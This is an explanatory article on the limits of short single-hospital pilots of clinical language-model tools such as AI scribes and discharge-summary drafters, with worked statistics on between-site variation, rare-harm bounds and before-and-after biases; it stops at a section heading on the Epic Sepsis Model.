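# Why short single-centre pilots of clinical AI tools say little about long-term operational integration

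## What does a short hospital pilot of a language-model tool measure?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. Hospitals use these models to write notes, letters and messages and to search old records. Before paying for a tool everywhere, a hospital often tries it in one place, with a small group of users, for a few weeks or months. Here, "pilot" means a first live trial of this kind, in which clinicians use the output for real patients, but many papers use the word more loosely. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a "pilot" randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, in which the 17 physicians who finished the study wrote letters about six simulated patients, so nobody's care depended on the result.

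A hospital that gets good results from a pilot may conclude that the tool will work for everyone and keep working. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on what the pilot measured and who was responsible for catching the tool's mistakes.

### Five uses, and who checks the output

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation, with the patient's consent, and drafts the clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the usual safeguard, which is that the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. Because the clinician was in the room, they can check the draft against a fresh memory of the consultation.

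Discharge summaries are harder to check. A discharge summary is the letter that tells the family doctor or outpatient clinic what happened during a hospital stay. The tool drafts it from the notes in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main software for patient notes, results and orders. The ward doctor or physician assistant who would otherwise have written the letter then corrects the draft, but may barely know the patient. April Liang, a hospital physician on the research team in a Stanford pilot, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before they went home, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Doctors are also least able to check these patients' drafts from memory.

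Chart search and summary tools answer a clinician's question about a patient's record or condense a long record. The clinician who uses the tool checks its output, which may never become a document that needs signing. General-purpose assistants are harder to categorise because clinicians use them for several kinds of task. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic in which hospital physicians first used the model mainly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, and later more for documentation, summaries and research.

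*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at the University Medical Center in Groningen, in the Netherlands, that did not let clinicians send a draft reply to a patient without reviewing it. This built-in safeguard ensures that clinicians open a draft before sending it, but it can't ensure that they read it carefully.

Decision support software suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments, which the clinician accepts or rejects. This case is difficult because the safeguard is the same clinical judgement the tool is meant to improve.

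### From old records to routine care

Evaluation usually has five stages, each answering a different question. The cheapest is a retrospective test, which runs the tool on old records to see whether its output is good enough to justify further testing. Before the Groningen message tool went live, the team tested each version of the tool's instructions on at least 20 old messages per category, over three to six rounds. Six physicians then spent three months testing the tool in a dummy copy of the system.

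The next stage is a silent evaluation, in which the tool runs on live data but clinicians don't see the output. The team can learn whether the tool copes with the hospital's real data and volume before it can hurt anyone. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) falls between this stage and the one before it. For letters that Groningen physicians had finished in one week of April 2025, a tool inside the hospital's EHR wrote its own versions from the same patients' notes. Eight clinicians, who did not know which version was which, rated 292 pairs. Total scores were equal, with the physicians' letters rated higher on completeness and the model's on conciseness. However, both reviewers were willing to rely on the letter for 95.5% of the physicians' letters, compared with 85.3% of the model's. The hospital had switched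 the tool on only for the study, and no model-written letter reached a patient's doctor.

A small live pilot is the first stage at which the tool's output can affect care. It tests whether clinicians can use the output sensibly under working conditions and whether anything is going badly wrong. It generally can't show whether patients or staff are better off than they would have been without the tool, because that takes a comparative trial.

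Results can look different when a tool is tested in a randomised trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. The researchers judged the tool safe and any benefit probably modest. A randomised comparison of discharge summaries, with 786 patients, is also planned, according to Veeva's trial-register entry *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*.

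Monitoring after launch is the last stage and has no natural end date. It checks whether the tool still does what it did when the hospital approved it. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed live deployments and listed the lack of such monitoring among the problems it found.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the pilot stage. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries because guidelines that existed or were in development covered offline tests and large comparative studies, but not first live use. Of its 27 items, 17 are specific to AI. It has four aims: evidence of clinical usefulness at small scale, safety, human factors (how people and the tool work together) and preparation for a larger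 trial. The closest comparison in medicine is phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look for harm and signs of benefit before a phase 3 trial measures efficacy at scale.

The DECIDE-AI checklist has no item on cost. The experts considered two items on health economics, scored them lower than everything else, and dropped them after many commented that cost belonged to a separate kind of evaluation. That is defensible for a guideline on early studies, but a team can follow it fully without reporting what the tool costs to run. A completed checklist also doesn't prove that a study was live, since Mehri and colleagues filled one in for their blinded comparison. Vasey's group wrote the guideline for decision support, so anyone evaluating a scribe has to adapt it, as Ekstrom (2026) did in *Beyond Time Saved* when comparing scribe studies.

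### What operational integration would look like

A tool has reached operational integration when staff routinely use and check it, and the hospital maintains, supports and pays for it without relying on a project team. An observer could look for six signs of this.

| Sign | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Routine use | Most eligible clinicians use the tool for most eligible cases, and nobody has to remind them |
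| Maintained checking | Clinicians find and correct errors as reliably in the tenth month as in the first week |
| Stable performance | The error rate of the output holds while patients, note templates and model versions change |
| Support | Named staff fix faults and train newcomers as part of their ordinary jobs |
| Funding | The cost sits in a regular budget, with no grant or trial licence behind it |
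| Survival of change | Use continues after a software upgrade, and after the first enthusiasts have left |

Little of what a hospital needs to use a tool routinely comes with the software. *The MediVoice implementation journey* describes an AI scribe that the National University Health System in Singapore built and piloted in several clinical settings. Expanding its use took backing from leadership, training for each role, user champions and supporting infrastructure. After that, the team said routine use would still require integration with the patient record, better speech recognition and firm governance.

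Other deployments start out closer to long-term integration. *Berta* describes an open-source scribe that emergency physicians used for eight months at 105 urban and rural facilities. Use on that scale takes substantial support, so it bears on the first and fourth signs in a way that a ward pilot can't. It would still take a separate audit of the notes to learn whether physicians were reading them properly by the eighth month.

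### One pilot taken apart

After the blinded comparison, the Groningen researchers gave the drafting tool to working clinicians. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 4 physician assistants generated 379 discharge-summary drafts over nine weeks. That is about 15 drafts per person, or fewer than two a week, so most users were still new to the tool when the study ended.

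Users copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions. That is a respectable rate for an optional new tool, and a record of what users did is better evidence than their opinions. But the team could trace recognisable model text in only 29.1% of the final letters. If the two percentages have the same base, about half of the copied drafts left no recognisable text in the final letter. Some doctors may have checked the text and rewritten it thoroughly, while others may have pasted it, disliked it and deleted it. We can't tell from these percentages how often each happened, or how many errors remained in the model text that was kept.

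The same hospital's message tool shows a similar gap. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but the final message had more than a 10% word match with the draft in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total. Quoting "58% adoption" from either study is incomplete without the second number.

The remaining figures from the discharge pilot are self-reported. Of those who answered, 86.9% said they spent less time on documentation, 60.9% felt less administrative workload, and 91.3% intended to keep using the tool. These percentages fit 20, 14 and 21 people out of 23, so one changed answer would move each by more than four points. Surveys at the end of a pilot can also miss the people with the least favourable views of the tool. In the Mayo Clinic pilot, the response rate fell from 71.4% at the start to 48.6% at the end, and the 88.2% who reported using the model in the final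 survey were 15 people out of 17.

A perceived time saving may not be a real one, and Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the time accurately remains difficult. The Stanford pilot measured both perceived and logged time. For ten weeks, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received draft summaries by secure email every morning. They believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the EHR time logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, which varied by user. epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that the difference in the logs was not statistically significant. The physicians' burnout scores did fall, and the researchers' explanation is that correcting a draft feels like less effort than starting from nothing. That relief may well be worth paying for, but it is a different benefit from saved time, and the 86.9% figure doesn't support a hospital's plan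 to recover the cost through shorter working hours.

The 91.3% needs similar care because it records a wish expressed while the project was still new. Nadalini and colleagues put "high adoption" in their title, which is fair for a first nine weeks. Of the six signs of integration, the pilot gives early evidence of routine use among 25 people and a little indirect evidence of checking. Stable performance takes longer to assess, and the hospital only partly controls it. In the team's earlier test, the EHR vendor, Epic, chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it. A nine-week project can't show who will train next year's residents, which budget will pay for the licence, or whether the tool will stay in use after a change of software.

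Stanford's pilot ended in October 2025, and physicians kept using the tool in routine care for another six months. In April 2026 the hospital switched it off, ahead of the rollout of a similar product from its EHR supplier. Clinicians had wanted the tool and used it, but the hospital withdrew it for a reason that none of the pilot's measurements could have detected.

### What pilots do well

Pilots are still worthwhile because they are a cheap and effective way to find faults that are common, obvious or built into the workflow.

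Some of these faults are in the system that runs the model and supplies its data. In the blinded Groningen test, six of 300 eligible letters were excluded because the tool generated nothing. The model also received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only where somebody had written them into a note. A team that knows this before launch can warn users what the draft is likely to miss. Other faults are in the language. An early version of the Groningen message tool turned "hearing loss" into "no ears" in Dutch. Retrospective testing caught the error, and the team fixed it while still adjusting the instructions. This is a good argument for not skipping the earlier stages, because the team then has fewer such faults to find during the live pilot and can concentrate on problems that appear only in live use.

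Clinicians reading a tool's drafts quickly find its frequent errors. In feedback on 100 Stanford drafts, physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. At rates like the first two, ward staff learn within days what to look for. The pilot also produced specific cases for debate. One draft mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were there to prevent an unrelated problem. The physician thought this was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk. The team's abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, gives harm as the pilot's primary outcome, and a disagreement like this is a useful warning to anyone planning to count harms in a larger study. A few hundred drafts are too few to show how often rare errors occur.

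Live use also shows where clinicians spend their time. Groningen clinicians who built on a drafted reply spent less time writing than those who started from a blank page (74 seconds against 88), but more time before they began (53 seconds against 34). Total time was about the same (153 seconds against 157) because reading the draft used up the time it saved in writing. A designer could respond by making drafts shorter, for instance. The Singapore team also used its scribe pilots to improve the tool, running short cycles in which doctors, nurses and allied health staff tried it, commented, and tried a revised version.

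A short pilot can also show whether a larger study is feasible. Mehri and colleagues had planned to measure how long letters took to complete, but the EHR did not yet offer that measurement. Nadalini and colleagues also had difficulty measuring time in live use, and concluded that later evaluations will need to solve this problem. These findings are valuable because a hospital that launched a large trial of time savings without them would have discovered the problem at much greater expense.

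### How much evidence lies beyond the pilot stage

Short hospital pilots of language-model tools measure little relative to the volume of publication. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort the literature and counted 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style questions, and 1,048 used real patient data. Of the studies using real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, fewer than one in fifty. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples under 30.

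A study can use real patient data without testing a tool in live use, for example by running it on old charts. Artsi and colleagues searched for studies of language models in live clinical settings, up to April 2025, and included four. That must be an undercount, though the true number was still small. Their search returned only 334 records, and Ekstrom's sample includes two 2024 evaluations of scribes in live use that are not among the four.

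Pooling the existing studies doesn't help much yet. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians working with a model to clinicians working alone, but only three contributed to the estimate for time. The average difference was 0.4 minutes, with a range from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

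Single-site testing of clinical AI predates language models. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023. Most tested imaging tools, and only three tested systems that worked with free text. Fifty-four (63%) took place at a single centre, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. The main result was favourable in 81% of trials, though Han's group thought publication bias had probably inflated that figure. Of the 52 trials that measured operating time, 18 found that work got significantly faster and 13 that it got slower. In gastroenterology, where most tools helped doctors spot lesions on video, two trials reported faster work and twelve reported slower. A tool can succeed at its clinical task and still slow the department down, and such delays help determine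 whether people keep using it.

Newer reviews report trial design and duration more fully than the number of sites. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, which covers 54 randomised trials published up to 2025, lists only four that randomised whole groups, such as clinics or wards, instead of individuals. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 trials, with a median follow-up of six months among those that specified one; 11 trials ran for a year or more. These periods are longer than a nine-week pilot, but follow-up in such trials usually measures how long researchers watched the patients, and clinicians may have used the tool for much less time or much more.

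Ekstrom tabulated the length of follow-up in six prominent evaluations of AI scribes, the tools whose use has spread fastest. Three lasted ten weeks or less, and only one reached about a year. The sample was deliberately selected and had a single reviewer, so the proportions mean little, but people running these tools also report a lack of data on long-term use. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study from a single medical group, calls this a major limitation of the scribe literature and cites one recent exception, a one-year follow-up at Kaiser Permanente in California.

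## What can one hospital and a few weeks prove?

Suppose a hospital tries an AI scribe for two months and finds that clinicians save 60 seconds per note. That number is a sum:

pilot estimate = average effect across hospitals + this hospital's departure from the average + sampling error

The average effect is what a typical hospital could expect from the tool. The departure is how far this hospital's effect differs from that average because of whatever makes it unusual, such as slow typists or a note template that happens to suit the tool. Sampling error comes from which clinicians and visits happened to be in the study. Doubling the number of visits reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the average effect or the departure, and the pilot's own data can't separate those two. A saving of 60 seconds could mean that the tool saves 60 seconds at a typical hospital, or that it saves only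 20 there and does unusually well at this one.

Statisticians use the same model in random-effects meta-analysis, which combines studies whose true effects differ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that people who use the method focus too much on the average effect. Anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool at a new hospital needs a prediction for that hospital, and the prediction has to allow for between-site variation, the spread in the true effect from one hospital to another.

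### The interval for the next hospital

Suppose the saving of 60 seconds has a standard error of 10 seconds (the usual measure of sampling error), and the true saving varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The pilot's 95% interval is 60 ± 1.96 × 10, or about 40 to 80 seconds. This shows a clear success, but only for the pilot hospital in those two months.

A second hospital's true saving also differs from the average, with a variance of 30². The pilot's estimate includes another 30² of variance from the pilot hospital's own difference from the average, and 10² from sampling error. The gap between the pilot's estimate and the second hospital's true saving therefore has a variance of 2 × 30² + 10² = 1,900, or a standard deviation of about 44 seconds. The 95% interval for the second hospital's saving runs from about −25 to 145 seconds. On these numbers, it has roughly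 a one in twelve chance of losing time and a one in four chance of saving less than 30 seconds. Quadrupling the visits in the pilot would at best halve the standard error, which would move the bottom of the interval from −25 to −24 seconds.

Almost everything depends on the figure of 30, which the pilot can't supply. The usual formula for such an interval, given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies, so it needs at least three. With one hospital, somebody has to assume the spread or borrow it from other research. Here is the same pilot under four assumptions:

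| Assumed standard deviation between hospitals (seconds) | 95% interval for the saving at a new hospital (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 80 |
| 10 | 26 to 94 |
| 20 | 1 to 119 |
| 30 | −25 to 145 |

A manager elsewhere who plans on 40 to 80 seconds has, perhaps without noticing, chosen the top row.

Even the widest of these intervals may be too optimistic. The calculation treats hospitals as what Higgins and colleagues call exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have told in advance which would do better. That is hard to believe if a hospital volunteered for the pilot because it had an enthusiastic lead and a good IT department. Such a hospital would probably do better than average, so the interval for an ordinary hospital should be lower as well as wide.

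The few weeks of the pilot are a sample too. A hospital that only wants to predict its own results can ignore the variation between hospitals, since whatever sets it apart from the average will also affect its future results. But it has observed only one period, with one set of staff and one version of the software. If the true saving varies from quarter to quarter, the same arithmetic applies with quarters in place of hospitals, and more visits in the same two months won't narrow the forecast for next year by much.

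### No serious harm in 379 cases

A time saving shows up in thousands of notes, but serious harm from a wrong discharge letter should be rare. Nadalini and colleagues' nine-week pilot produced 379 drafts. Even if someone had followed up every case and found no serious harm, a pilot this small would provide very little evidence about how often such harm occurs.

If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 379 clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^379. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.8%, the upper 95% limit. A higher rate would have produced at least one harm in more than 95% of such pilots. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n for zero events in n cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At a hospital with 30,000 discharges a year, another invented figure, a rate of 3/379 would mean about 237 harmed patients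 a year. That volume is plausible, since Mehri and colleagues counted 1,065 discharges from the Groningen hospital in a single week.

The true number could be zero, so the 237 is not a forecast. But a clean pilot of this size can't distinguish a hospital with no such harms from one with four a week. Suppose the tool seriously harmed one patient in every 1,000, or 30 a year at this hospital. About 68% of pilots with 379 cases would record no serious harm. Ruling out that rate requires about 3,000 cases with no serious harm, which would have taken the Dutch pilot about 16 months at its pace of 42 drafts a week.

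Counting all 379 drafts also overstates the evidence, because a draft that nobody uses has little chance to harm anyone, and clinicians copied text in only 58.5% of admissions. If that share applies to all 379 drafts, clinicians used text from about 222 of them, and the limit for those cases rises to 1.3%.

Clustering weakens the result further. Twenty-five people generated about 15 drafts each, and someone who reads drafts carefully will probably catch the errors in all 15. Multicentre trials have the same problem. *Accounting for center in the Early External Cephalic Version trials* explains that patients in one centre may receive similar care, so their outcomes can be correlated, but the standard tests assume they are uncorrelated.

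The usual correction uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters (here, between clinicians). With m cases per clinician and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 15 cases each and an invented ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, and 379 cases carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. The upper limit rises to 1.9%, or about 570 patients a year. The correction is rough for events this rare, but raising the limit is correct.

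If one doctor in twenty signs drafts without reading them, a random group of 25 users has a 28% chance of including no such doctor. The pilot would then provide no evidence about the most dangerous way of using the tool, however many letters the group produced. This calculation also assumes a random group, which volunteers for a pilot are not.

Larger studies can estimate the risk of rare harm much more precisely. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles in which physicians used one of two scribes in roughly 15,000 visits and researchers recorded one mild adverse event. Zero serious events in 15,000 visits puts the upper limit on their rate near 0.02%, or six in 30,000. This holds only if someone noticed and reported every serious event. The physicians also said that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant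 inaccuracies, which may take longer than a two-month trial to harm a patient.

### What happened to the people without the tool

Many pilots compare the same clinicians before and during use of the tool, with no control group. The simplest check is to see what happened to colleagues who didn't use the tool over the same weeks.

The Permanente Medical Group, part of Kaiser Permanente in California, made an AI scribe available to 10,000 physicians and staff in October 2023. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3,442 physicians used it in the first ten weeks. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this rollout, users' average time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter, while non-users' time fell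 from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Users' time therefore fell by only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, more than non-users' time, so more than half of the apparent saving also occurred without the scribe.

Even the 12-second difference is uncertain, because each of the four averages is rounded to a tenth of a minute. The true difference could be anywhere between nothing and 24 seconds. The summary table in Kanaparthy's review mistakenly gives the larger number, 0.5 minutes, as the reduction compared to non-users, which doesn't match the averages in the review's text. The comparison also didn't include all 3,442 physicians who had tried the tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes the Kaiser analysis as limited to physicians with at least 100 scribe notes, and Tierney counted 968 who had used the tool in 100 or more encounters, so the "users" were probably the most active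 28%.

The UCLA trial shows the same pattern with a better control group, because it randomly assigned its 238 physicians to use a scribe or not. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds among physicians given Nabla, one of two products tested, and by 18 seconds among those given no scribe. A hospital running a before-and-after pilot of Nabla would have credited the tool with all 41 seconds, although its effect was closer to 23. The other product, Microsoft's DAX, cut writing time by 1.7% relative to the control group, with a 95% interval from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase. A hospital that ran a before-and-after pilot of DAX alone might easily have bought it because of a decrease that also occurred among physicians without a scribe.

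### Why before-and-after results move by themselves

Season is the most obvious possible confounder. The UCLA trial ran from early November to early January. Holidays, winter infections and the mix of routine and urgent visits all change how much clinicians have to write. Season can skew a result in either direction, depending on which months serve as the baseline, and a short pilot has no second winter for comparison. Software updates and changes in billing rules during the pilot can also skew the result either way.

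Clinicians are usually slower while they are learning a tool than they will be three months later, so an early average can understate the eventual time saving. Researchers often discard the first weeks for this reason. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, excluded the first week and analysed the next 28 days. That is reasonable for estimating performance after the learning period, but it also leaves out some of the time lost to learning the tool, which a hospital with a steady turnover of junior doctors will keep losing.

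The Melbourne team had a second good reason to drop that week. A representative of the software company was in the department, fixing problems and training people one to one, and the company then stayed away while data collection went on. Extra attention of this kind tends to inflate results, because users get help that won't be there later and know that somebody is interested in how they do. Surveys are especially prone to this effect. The questionnaires in the Hawaii pilot discussed below weren't anonymous, and it can be hard to tell a project team that their project hasn't helped. Attention can also make a tool appear to save less time, if clinicians who know that researchers will examine their notes check drafts more carefully than usual.

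Volunteers are a harder problem because they may differ from the clinicians who would use the tool in a general rollout. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used a scribe in a three-month pilot at the University of Chicago with 478 who did not. The volunteers already scored higher on the EHR supplier's measure of proficiency with the system, 4.8 against 3.7. People who are good with software may get more out of a new tool than their colleagues would, which makes the pilot look better than a general rollout, but they may also have less time left to save, which makes it look worse. Clinicians who volunteer because paperwork takes up their evenings have more to gain than most. Volunteering probably inflates results on balance, as is usually assumed, but the direction of the bias can't be determined from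 the study design. The study also excluded clinicians who signed up and never used the scribe, which removes some of the failures.

Clinicians may also choose which cases they use a tool for. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, emergency physicians decided patient by patient whether to switch the scribe on. A comparison with their other patients would make the tool look slow if they reserved it for long consultations with a lot of conversation, and fast if they reserved it for simple ones.

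Regression to the mean inflates results whenever a hospital picks people or departments because their numbers are bad. A very high measurement is usually part real difference and part bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. Suppose a department averages 6 minutes per note and offers the scribe to clinicians who averaged 9 minutes last quarter. If the correlation between one quarter and the next is 0.8, those clinicians will average 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 minutes next quarter even without the scribe. That is an apparent saving of 36 seconds per note, more than Nabla achieved against its control group.

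Something like this may have happened in Chicago with the time clinicians took to close a patient's visit in the record. The median fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours among scribe users and rose from 16.9 to 17.7 hours among non-users, so the users started out slower and ended at about the same level as the non-users. When Pearlman's team weighted the two groups to match on 11 characteristics, including previous closing time, the estimated effect was a 14% reduction, with an interval from a 32% reduction to an 8% increase. The tool may still have helped, but the seven-hour drop is poor evidence that it did.

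A control group doesn't always shrink the result, though. The Chicago users' median time in notes fell by 0.5 minutes and the non-users' by 0.2, which suggests a small benefit, but the weighted comparison gave a saving of 1.8 minutes. Part of the gap is probably because the weighted model estimates means, and a few clinicians with very long note times pull the mean well above the median. A control group is useful because leaving it out introduces an error of unknown size and sign. Even this one is imperfect, since Pearlman and colleagues accept that the groups could differ in an "early adopter" temperament that none of their variables captured.

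Randomising clinicians, as UCLA did, controls for season, regression to the mean and most of the volunteer problem within the study, but it doesn't make the participants typical. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier report of the same trial, the team recruited physicians through referrals from leaders and department-wide e-mails. The result is therefore a fair estimate for physicians recruited in these ways.

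### The heavy users in Hawaii

Hawaii Pacific Health, a group with four hospitals and 70 clinics, recruited 80 volunteers to try an AI scribe from December 2024 to February 2025. Seventy-nine finished, producing more than 25,600 notes in 23 specialties. The main result in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* is a 21% fall in time spent on notes, or 13.6 minutes a day.

That saving comes from the EHR time logs of only 45 of the 79 clinicians, the "high users" who had the scribe write at least 60% of their notes. Clinicians keep using a tool partly because it saves them time, and those it slows down go back to typing. Selecting the heavy users after the fact can therefore make the average saving look larger than it was across the whole group.

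This changes the saving a hospital could budget for. If the other 34 volunteers saved nothing, the average across all 79 was 7.7 minutes a day, a little over half the published figure. If those 34 each lost five minutes a day to failed drafts and second attempts with the scribe, the average was 5.6. Both figures rest on invented assumptions about the missing group, which the researchers could have replaced with data from the logs. They list the small number of high users as a limitation because it reduces statistical power. I would worry more about the selection, because a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias.

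The pilot had no control group, so the 13.6 minutes may include the general fall in note time also seen at Kaiser and UCLA. The team excluded November, when the volunteers were learning the system, and does not say which months were the baseline, so readers can't judge the effect of season.

The survey results, which cover all 79 volunteers, are much more favourable. The number who reported spending eight or more hours a week in the record outside clinic fell from 25 to 6. In the logs, high users' time in the record outside working hours fell from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day, but the interval around that change runs from almost six minutes saved to one minute added. The abstract concludes that the scribe decreased time in the record outside work hours, but the data are also consistent with no change.

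Studies of AI scribes often report results by level of use. One study in Kanaparthy and colleagues' review found a 28.8% reduction in note time among high users, who were 19 of 110 clinicians. In Chicago, the quarter of users who relied on the scribe most cut their median note time by 3.7 minutes, while the quarter who used it least showed no change. The heaviest users started at 10.5 minutes per visit, against 7.5 for users as a whole, so they had more time to save and more room for regression to the mean. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports the same pattern in a later multi-site study, with the largest reductions among clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits.

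Heavier users of AI scribes repeatedly show larger time savings, and this pattern is probably partly real, since a scribe can't save time in a visit where it is off. But that doesn't mean light users would save as much as heavy users if a manager pushed them to use it more. The figure for heavy users can help a hospital that intends to take licences away from people who rarely use them. A hospital buying licences for everyone needs the average across everyone who gets one.

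### When a single large result deserves weight

If nearly every clinician at one hospital saves several minutes per note, one could reasonably take that as some evidence of what a nearby hospital might expect.

A large trial or a large effect does little to ensure that a single-centre result will hold elsewhere. Intensive care has a long record of single-hospital results and later attempts to repeat them. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* (Kotani, Turi and colleagues, 2023) identified 19 single-centre trials in three leading journals that reported a significant fall in deaths. Many of the effects were very large. In one trial of a treatment for septic shock, 49% of treated patients died, compared with 81% of the others. Researchers later ran multicentre trials of 16 of the 19 interventions. These confirmed the benefit for one, found no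 significant difference for 14, and found more deaths with one, intensive insulin treatment. That treatment had cut hospital deaths from 8.0% to 4.6% among 1,548 patients at one centre, but in a trial with 6,104 patients at 42 centres, deaths rose from 25% to 28%.

Not all of that can be attributed to the single centre. Kotani's group selected trials because they were positive, and most were small, with a median of 231 patients. Small trials often reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so disappointing follow-up results were likely even if every hospital were identical. The broader evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* combines two studies of published trials and finds that single-centre trials overestimate effects by about 22% compared with multicentre ones. In one of the two, the difference was no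 longer significant after adjustment for sample size. Sampling error is less of a problem for a scribe study, which measures note times thousands of times, than for a trial that counts deaths, which are much scarcer. But the risk that the hospital is unusual is just as great.

Consistent results across clinicians in one hospital are weak evidence that a tool will work in another. If 40 clinicians all save time, the result doesn't depend on one or two enthusiasts. But all 40 share the same EHR set-up, training and managers. If the tool works because of one of these, we would expect all 40 to save time, and their consistency doesn't show whether the next hospital has the same advantage.

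Single-centre studies can also be misleadingly negative. Park, Grais and colleagues (2021), in *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*, point out that a trial at one location may miss a treatment that works in general because it happens not to work there. When a hospital drops a tool after a poor pilot, the result reflects that hospital's circumstances and doesn't show that the tool would fail elsewhere.

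A result from one site can apply elsewhere if we know why the tool worked. Park's group gives the example of vitamin A supplements for newborns. Twelve trials had enrolled 168,460 babies, but the evidence on infant deaths was still inconclusive, with conflicting results from places where vitamin A deficiency among mothers differed widely. A supplement should help where people lack the vitamin. A health ministry that knows this can look up its own deficiency rate, and one good trial in a similar population may be more useful to it than the average of all twelve.

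A scribe saves the time clinicians used to spend writing notes, minus the time they now spend reading and correcting drafts, in the visits where they use it. A second hospital needs to know how long its own clinicians currently spend writing notes, since those who already write very little have little time to save. Pearlman's team suspects this is why surgeons in Chicago showed no clear benefit. The hospital also needs to know how many of its visits the tool can handle, since the Chicago scribe supported only English conversations. Finally, it needs to know how long reading and correcting drafts takes, which can be learned from a pilot only if somebody measures reading and writing separately, as the Groningen team did for patient messages.

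If a pilot reports all of this and the second hospital matches on each point, the between-site spread is smaller, because the known differences no longer contribute to it. The forecast then moves up the table from the row for 30 seconds towards the row for 10, but how far is a judgement. The Chicago results are a reason for caution. With the same software over the same three months, the estimated saving in note time was 22% for clinicians in hospital-based clinics and 6% for those working offsite, and the offsite figure was compatible with no saving. The researchers offer no specific explanation. Until someone finds one, a hospital with mostly offsite clinics has no good way to choose between the two numbers.

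Some findings need no such matching. If a tool invents a drug allergy at one hospital, every other customer with the same version should look for that error. A pilot can also refute a claim that something is impossible, such as that no scribe could cope with a noisy emergency department. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but it can't establish rates or averages, such as how often the tool invents allergies or how much time it saves in the next noisy department.

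## Why do results differ from one hospital to another?

Few clinical AI tools have run at enough hospitals for anyone to measure how much their results vary. The best-studied exception is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, the EHR supplier, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It is a statistical formula, not a language model, but it has been in use longer than language-model tools. Its scores are also much easier to check than a drafted note, because researchers can compare them with what later happened to the patient.

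### The sepsis model's record

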